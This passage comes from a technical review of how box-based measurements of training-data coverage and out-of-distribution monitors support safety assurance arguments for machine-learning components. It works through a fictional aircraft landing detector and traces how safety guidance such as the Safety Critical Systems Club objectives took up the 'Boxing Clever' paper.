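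Boxes have also proved useful inside neural networks. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) places them around activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. This avoids the difficulty with pixels, because a network's later layers tend to produce similar activations for images of the same class. Henzinger and colleagues take the idea of boxes from program analysis and do not cite Ashmore and Hill.

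Ashmore and Hill build the monitor by running the training data through the network and keeping the activations for the images it classifies correctly. They divide each class into clusters and draw the tightest box around each cluster. In operation, the network predicts a class, and the monitor accepts the prediction if the activations fall in one of that class's boxes. Otherwise it returns "do not know". In a test with handwritten digits, checking 10,000 images took two seconds.

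Henzinger and colleagues also show how to use data to choose how much leeway to allow. For each input outside the boxes, they calculate how much a box would have to grow to include it, then plot false warnings against missed novelties for different amounts of growth. In a test with a network trained on five digits and given five new ones, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all the false warnings. An engineer could set the margin around the unit hypercube in the same way.

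A more recent version replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score. In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) count how many monitored values fall outside the nearest box for the predicted class. They tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, by comparing pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image. The unfamiliar image scored higher in about 88% of pairs when it came from a very different data set, and in about 77% when it was more like the training data.

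In their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) identify this gap between very unfamiliar and slightly unfamiliar inputs as an open problem. They recommend monitoring both single inputs and whole distributions, over periods short enough to catch a sudden lighting failure and long enough to catch the slow growth of plants around a farm robot. Ashmore and Hill's two checks cover both single inputs and distributions, but their paper does not say how long a batch should last.

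Hodge and colleagues warn that unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily unsafe. For example, a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings should work just as well under black ones, but a detector that weighs every feature equally may raise an alarm. Boxes have this weakness because they check every feature, whether or not the model relies on it. Hodge and colleagues also note that few papers report how long their detectors take to run, and fewer still report the worst case. Boxes do well on worst-case run time because checking an input against one box takes at most 2d comparisons.

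### Whether a detected shift means lower accuracy

Some shifts do no harm. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite range. Their methods detected the shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. They also found a significant but harmless difference between the standard training and test images of handwritten digits, which arose partly because the 6s in the training set lean slightly to the right.

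Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, found both harmless and harmful shifts in hospital data. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, and its performance barely changed on later records. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data, its performance clearly fell.

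Shift detectors can also miss shifts that make a model less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues tested several detectors on such shifts in a heart disease data set and a set of photographs. One detector, which learns to tell old inputs from new ones, caught the shift in 98% of trials with 50 heart patients but only 4% with 50 photographs. Their own method measures how often plausible alternative versions of the model disagree with it on new inputs. It caught the shift in 69% of the heart trials and 74% of the photograph trials. An earlier method also based on disagreement caught it in 82% and 83%.

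Accuracy can fall even when the relationship between inputs and labels appears stable. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector got steadily worse over four periods as its inputs shifted, although the study found no significant change in which inputs indicated fraud. A monitor for covariate shift is meant to warn of this kind of harm.

The cause of a shift matters as well as its size. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Customers may appear less active because they have stopped listening, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a fault in the data pipeline has replaced their activity with zeros, which does not.

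Leest and colleagues tried to estimate the model's F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) without new labels, by giving more weight to training-period customers who resembled the current ones. The estimate was off by 0.01 when behaviour had really changed, but by 0.16 when the pipeline had failed, which was worse than assuming nothing had changed. Nested boxes cannot distinguish these causes either, because they use only the recorded values.

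Labelling some of the new inputs is a more direct way to find out whether a shift has harmed the model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest starting with the inputs that differ most from the old data. In their experiments, this approximated the model's accuracy well with labels for 0.1% to 1% of the inputs.

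## How the measurements support a safety argument, and who took them up

An assessor needs more than a list of gaps in a data set to judge whether an aircraft is safe to fly. Someone has to connect the list to a claim about the aircraft and gather any other evidence needed to support that claim. Banks and Ashmore's example, a fictional landing detector, is simple enough to show how this is done.

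### A worked argument for the landing detector

Banks and Ashmore's aircraft lands on unprepared strips, where a weight-on-wheels switch would not work, so the designers rely on a neural network instead. The team records a light aircraft landing on different surfaces in different conditions. Because recordings are expensive and some failures are too dangerous to stage, the team uses a generative tool to turn the recordings into a larger, partly synthetic training set.

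A short assurance argument for this detector could have one main claim and three supporting claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Main claim: the detector is acceptably safe for landings on unprepared strips, within stated limits | The three claims below |
| The training data represents the landings that the limits allow | Flight records, label checks, sample counts, searches for empty hyper-rectangles (EHRs) |
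| The trained network classifies those landings accurately enough | Tests on flights that the team kept out of training |
| The aircraft stays safe when the detector gets an unfamiliar input or gives a wrong answer | Tests of the input monitor and the fallback |

Box measurements support the safety argument's claim about training data, and the input monitor uses the same boxes. The measurements provide no evidence about the network's accuracy.

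Suppose the recordings cover heights from 0 to 300 metres and airspeeds from 0 to 90 knots (these numbers are invented). The largest EHR spans heights above 50 metres at airspeeds below 45 knots, and fills about 42% of the unit hypercube. A pilot would dismiss it because the aircraft can't fly that slowly. A much smaller EHR spans heights below 3 metres at airspeeds above 70 knots. Nobody recorded a landing that fast, although gusty wind or a faulty flap could make one necessary.

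The second gap matters far more to safety, but it fills only 0.01 × 0.22, or about 0.2%, of the hypercube. A random search would start inside it about once in 450 runs, and an engineer who looked only at the largest EHR would miss it. If the team repeated the search with only the samples below 10 metres, rescaled to fill the hypercube, the gap would fill about 7% of it. The team should therefore search separately in the parts of the input domain where a mistake would be most dangerous.

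The team can then restrict how the aircraft is used because of the gap. If sample counts show that few recorded landings were faster than 65 knots, the team could require the aircraft to abandon any approach above that speed. If the aircraft still descends below 3 metres at more than 70 knots, the input monitor detects that the reading is inside the EHR, and the aircraft disregards the detector and climbs away. The team can raise the limit after recording faster landings, retraining the network and testing it again. Banks and Ashmore outline the same process, in which sparse data may lead to restrictions on operational use until the team collects more.

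An assessor should also look for reasons why the argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a report sponsored by Dstl, calls these "argument defeaters" and includes templates for them, as well as for a component that uses machine learning. At least two defeaters apply here.

Synthetic data can hide gaps in the recorded data. If the generative tool invents some landings at 80 knots, the empty hyper-rectangle (EHR) disappears, although nobody has learned how the aircraft behaves at that speed. The team should search the recorded flights for EHRs before adding synthetic flights.

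Surface and weather are not among the detector's four features. A wet strip might produce much the same accelerations, heights and airspeeds as a dry one, apart from the occasional false altimeter reading, so the boxes could look well filled even if every recorded landing was on dry ground. To find that gap, the team has to note the conditions of each flight and check which combinations of conditions it has covered. It would use those notes to set a limit such as "dry strips only".

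### Nine areas of confidence in the data

The claim about training data involves much more than coverage. Banks and Ashmore start from DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, and list seven properties that reviewers traditionally check in low-level requirements, such as accuracy and compatibility with the target computer. They translate these into nine areas where engineers need confidence in training data. They don't mention boxes, but it is fairly clear where box measurements would help:

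| The training data should | What box measurements add |
|---|---|
| D1. Relate to the intent of the high-level requirements | Outliers for an expert to examine |
| D2. Be free of bias | Uneven sample counts, if the bias affects the features |
| D3. Be sufficient | Sparse regions and EHRs |
| D4. Be correct in form and meaning | Extreme values and outliers that may be errors |
| D5. Cover normal conditions and failures | A count of samples near a chosen failure case |
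| D6. Be consistent with itself | Small boxes that contain conflicting labels |
| D7. Conform to standards | Nothing |
| D8. Suit the target computer | Nothing |
| D9. Be verifiable | Nothing directly |

Sufficiency is the closest match because Banks and Ashmore say it depends on diversity as well as quantity, and they identify sparse areas as a notable concern.

For failures (D5), Ashmore and Hill suggest including landings where the altimeter reads 100 feet while every other sensor indicates a landing. They consider it reasonable to cover one failed input, but not three at once. An engineer can centre a box on the suggested case and count the samples in it, but people who know the sensors have to list the failures worth checking, because the boxes can't generate that list.

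Banks and Ashmore's example for consistency (D6) is a very smooth landing in wet conditions. The accelerometers barely register it, and false reflections make the laser altimeter read high, so the sample looks like flight but has the label "landing". A small box around it would contain both labels. More data of the same kind wouldn't resolve the conflict, and they suggest the system may need another sensor.

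Correct labels are part of D4, but the boxes help to find only isolated labelling errors. One "landing" sample wrongly labelled "in the air" would stop a single-class region from growing past it, which an engineer might notice. If the team had swapped the two labels throughout, every box would keep the same shape and the same count. To find that error, the team would have to compare a selection of labels with video or some other independent record.

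Each of the seven traditional properties falls under at least one of the nine areas, which Banks and Ashmore take as a sign that the areas are necessary. They call the list a bare minimum and acknowledge that it may be incomplete. It leaves out, for instance, where the data came from and who controlled it. They illustrate only the first six areas, using the landing detector, so the list is a proposal that has not been tried on a real system.

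### The 2019 survey

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) included the box techniques in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of methods for producing evidence that a machine learning component is safe enough for its intended use. They divide the machine learning lifecycle into four stages: managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. For each stage, they set out the properties engineers should aim for, the available methods and the open problems.

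The survey covers single-class regions and EHRs under data management, where they support two of the desired properties, "Complete" and "Balanced". Completeness over the operational domain remains an open challenge (DM04 in the survey). The operational domain is the set of inputs the model is expected to receive in its intended use. It is usually much smaller than the input domain, and nobody has a full list of what it contains, so an engineer can't always tell whether an EHR is a real gap.

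Ashmore and colleagues also describe a loop between the stages. Data analysis can show that the team needs to collect more data, and if a model fails verification, the team returns to its data or its training. A gap takes less work to deal with when it is found early than when it is found after training, so it is worth running a quick box search even if later tests might expose the same problem.

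### The Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives

The Safety Critical Systems Club is a professional network for people who work on systems whose failure could cause harm. Its working group on autonomous systems publishes objectives that developers should show they have met, with a discussion of each and examples of how to meet it. The first edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Alexander, Ashmore, Banks and others, 2019), was a draft for discussion. (Banks here is Andrew Banks of the company LDRA, not Alec Banks of Dstl.) The draft cites "Boxing Clever" as a way to find typical and unusual samples, but not in its discussion of distribution shift.

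The numbering changed in the second edition, when the Safety Critical Systems Club (2020) moved one group of objectives to another level of the scheme. The third edition (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) extends many of the discussions and cites the paper under four objectives. In the table below, COM marks an objective for a single computation, such as an image classifier, and ARC marks one for the architecture around it.

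| Objective in 2022 | What developers should show | Use of "Boxing Clever" |
|---|---|---|
| COM1-3 | The data captures the behaviour they want from the algorithm | Cited for finding typical and outlier samples |
| COM1-4 | They have protected against harm from distribution shift | Cited as a method for finding rare samples that engineers can adapt to detect shift |
| COM2-4 | They have set boundaries on where the algorithm performs, and keep to them | Not cited, though the discussion uses the Iris data |
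| ARC1-2 | The system tolerates inputs inconsistent with the training data | Cited for the empty space inside the data's outer bounds |
| ARC1-4 | The system tolerates deliberate attacks | Cited as an early example of detecting adversarial inputs in operation |

The evidence does not fully support the citation under ARC1-4, because Ashmore and Hill did not test their boxes on adversarial examples. Such examples usually differ so little from the original inputs that they would tend to fall in the same boxes.

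Under COM2-4, the working group gives the example of an iris petal that is very wide and very short. Such a petal lies in the input domain, but the group considers it unreasonable to expect a correct prediction for it, because none occurs in nature. COM1-4 calls for similar techniques but focuses on the data, whereas COM2-4 gives more weight to the application and the rest of the system.

The discussion of ARC1-2 is the closest to Ashmore and Hill's check on single inputs, and the simplest monitor the working group describes is much like the hypercube check. The group notes that much of the space inside the bounds may contain no samples, and cites Lemley and colleagues' search as a way to find the empty parts. It also considers the leeway that Ashmore and Hill recommend for inputs just outside the bounds. Such a margin is hard to justify because a short distance in one feature may matter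 more than a long distance in another. A system that widens its bounds to include each new input could also extend them without limit.

The working group separates this check from the detection of distribution shift because developers often add synthetic samples to make each class equally common. This also affects the nested-box test. If a quarter of the landing detector's training samples are "in the air" but 95% of its readings in service are, the nested boxes will probably indicate a shift in any large batch, even though every reading could resemble the training samples. To avoid this, the team could compare each batch with a set of recorded flights left in their natural proportions.

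An appendix to the 2022 edition illustrates how the work could vary with how critical the computation is. "Basic" is roughly the least that any project should do, and would suit a computation that a highly reliable subsystem monitors. "Very High" is a plausible maximum. These are the activities closest to Ashmore and Hill's techniques:

| Activity | Basic | Very High |
|---|---|---|
| Check typical samples | Yes | Yes |
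| Check outliers | No | Yes |
| Summarise the data so that engineers can detect shift across several inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise the data so that engineers can detect shift in single inputs | No | Yes |
| Test whether the detection methods are adequate | No | Yes |
| Establish and check the boundaries of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Find holes in the data and confirm them with domain experts | No | Yes |
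| Find single-class regions and confirm them with domain experts | No | Yes |

The appendix does not cite "Boxing Clever" beside these activities, though holes and single-class regions are prominent in the paper. The Safety Critical Systems Club put the tables in an appendix because it had less confidence in them than in the objectives.

Some of the choices are questionable. A project at the Basic level could rely on a shift detector without testing whether it works, so the operator wouldn't know how far to trust its alarms. Finding holes by computer also takes little effort compared with having experts review them, so a Basic project could run the search and consult an expert only about holes that look dangerous.

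The Safety Critical Systems Club published a fourth edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4*, in February 2024. It has the same broad aim of giving practical guidance to many industries, with a focus on autonomous systems that use machine learning.

### How much of the take-up came from other people

Ashmore co-wrote the survey and contributed to the objectives, so their citations of "Boxing Clever" are partly Ashmore citing his own work. Other people did agree to include them. His co-authors on the survey, Calinescu and Paterson, were at the University of York. The 2022 edition of the objectives lists 33 contributors from companies, universities and public bodies. Ashmore is the only one from Dstl, and Hill is not listed. The working group notes that contributors do not necessarily agree with everything in the document.

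A citation in the objectives is a fairly weak endorsement. The working group presents its examples as ways to meet an objective at least in part, and says they are neither compulsory nor necessarily the best. By 2022 developers had applied the objectives to a number of projects, but a project could meet every objective without using a box.

The University of York's guidance involves some of the same people as this work and addresses similar concerns. Calinescu and Paterson also helped to write AMLAS, York's 2021 guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. AMLAS's lead author, Richard Hawkins, contributed to the club's 2022 edition, which maps its objectives to those of AMLAS and to York's earlier body of knowledge. SACE, York's guidance on whole autonomous systems, recommends that readers know about the 2022 edition. That recommendation is for the objectives as a whole, though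 it could lead a reader to "Boxing Clever".

Sahu and Carlan (2024), who worked outside this group at the company Edge Case Research in Munich, also cite the survey. Their paper, *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, cites it for the problem of unbalanced test data and as a source of data quality measures, but their own method uses other measures.

### The objection that data is not the model

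The main objection to using box measurements in a safety argument is that they describe the data rather than the model, which is what can cause harm. As adversarial examples show, a network can be confidently wrong about an input that is very close to a training sample, so an input in the middle of a dense single-class region could still get the wrong label. The network may also be right about an input in an EHR, if it has learned a pattern that continues across the gap.

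The measurements are usually defended as one item of evidence among several. The Safety Critical Systems Club has separate objectives for measuring performance and for tolerating wrong outputs. It expects even the best machine learning component to make errors far more often than traditional safety-critical software, and describes architectures that allow for this. In one, a simple conventional program runs beside the network and always behaves safely, though with poorer performance. A conventionally built switch selects which of the two controls the system. Much of the safety argument can then rest on the conventional parts, so a gap in the training data matters less.

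This reply works only if the measurements add something to the other evidence. Sahu and Carlan doubt that anyone has shown this for measures of data quality in general. They say researchers have proposed many such measures without indicating how using them helps to find or reduce a model's defects. They propose that an engineer measure the test data, add samples where the measure is too low, and check whether the model performs worse on the enlarged set. If it does, the measure has led to inputs that the model handles badly. The engineer then repeats the process with a different measure and adds a monitor to detect, during operation, inputs that the tests still don't cover.

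Sahu and Carlan tried this with a network that recognises stop signs and another that finds railway tracks in images. Both networks performed worse on the enlarged test sets. One of their measures counts combinations of conditions, such as weather and lighting, so it could reveal the lack of wet landings that the boxes would miss. But it has the same difficulty with unlikely combinations. It might list a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow as missing, and someone has to decide whether such a picture is worth finding.

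The same check would work for boxes. The landing detector's team could record some landings at 75 knots, inside the EHR, and compare the detector's error rate there with its rate at 60 knots. A much higher error rate at 75 knots would justify both the speed limit and the search that led to it. If the rates were similar and the team had recorded enough fast landings to trust the comparison, it would have grounds to relax the limit.
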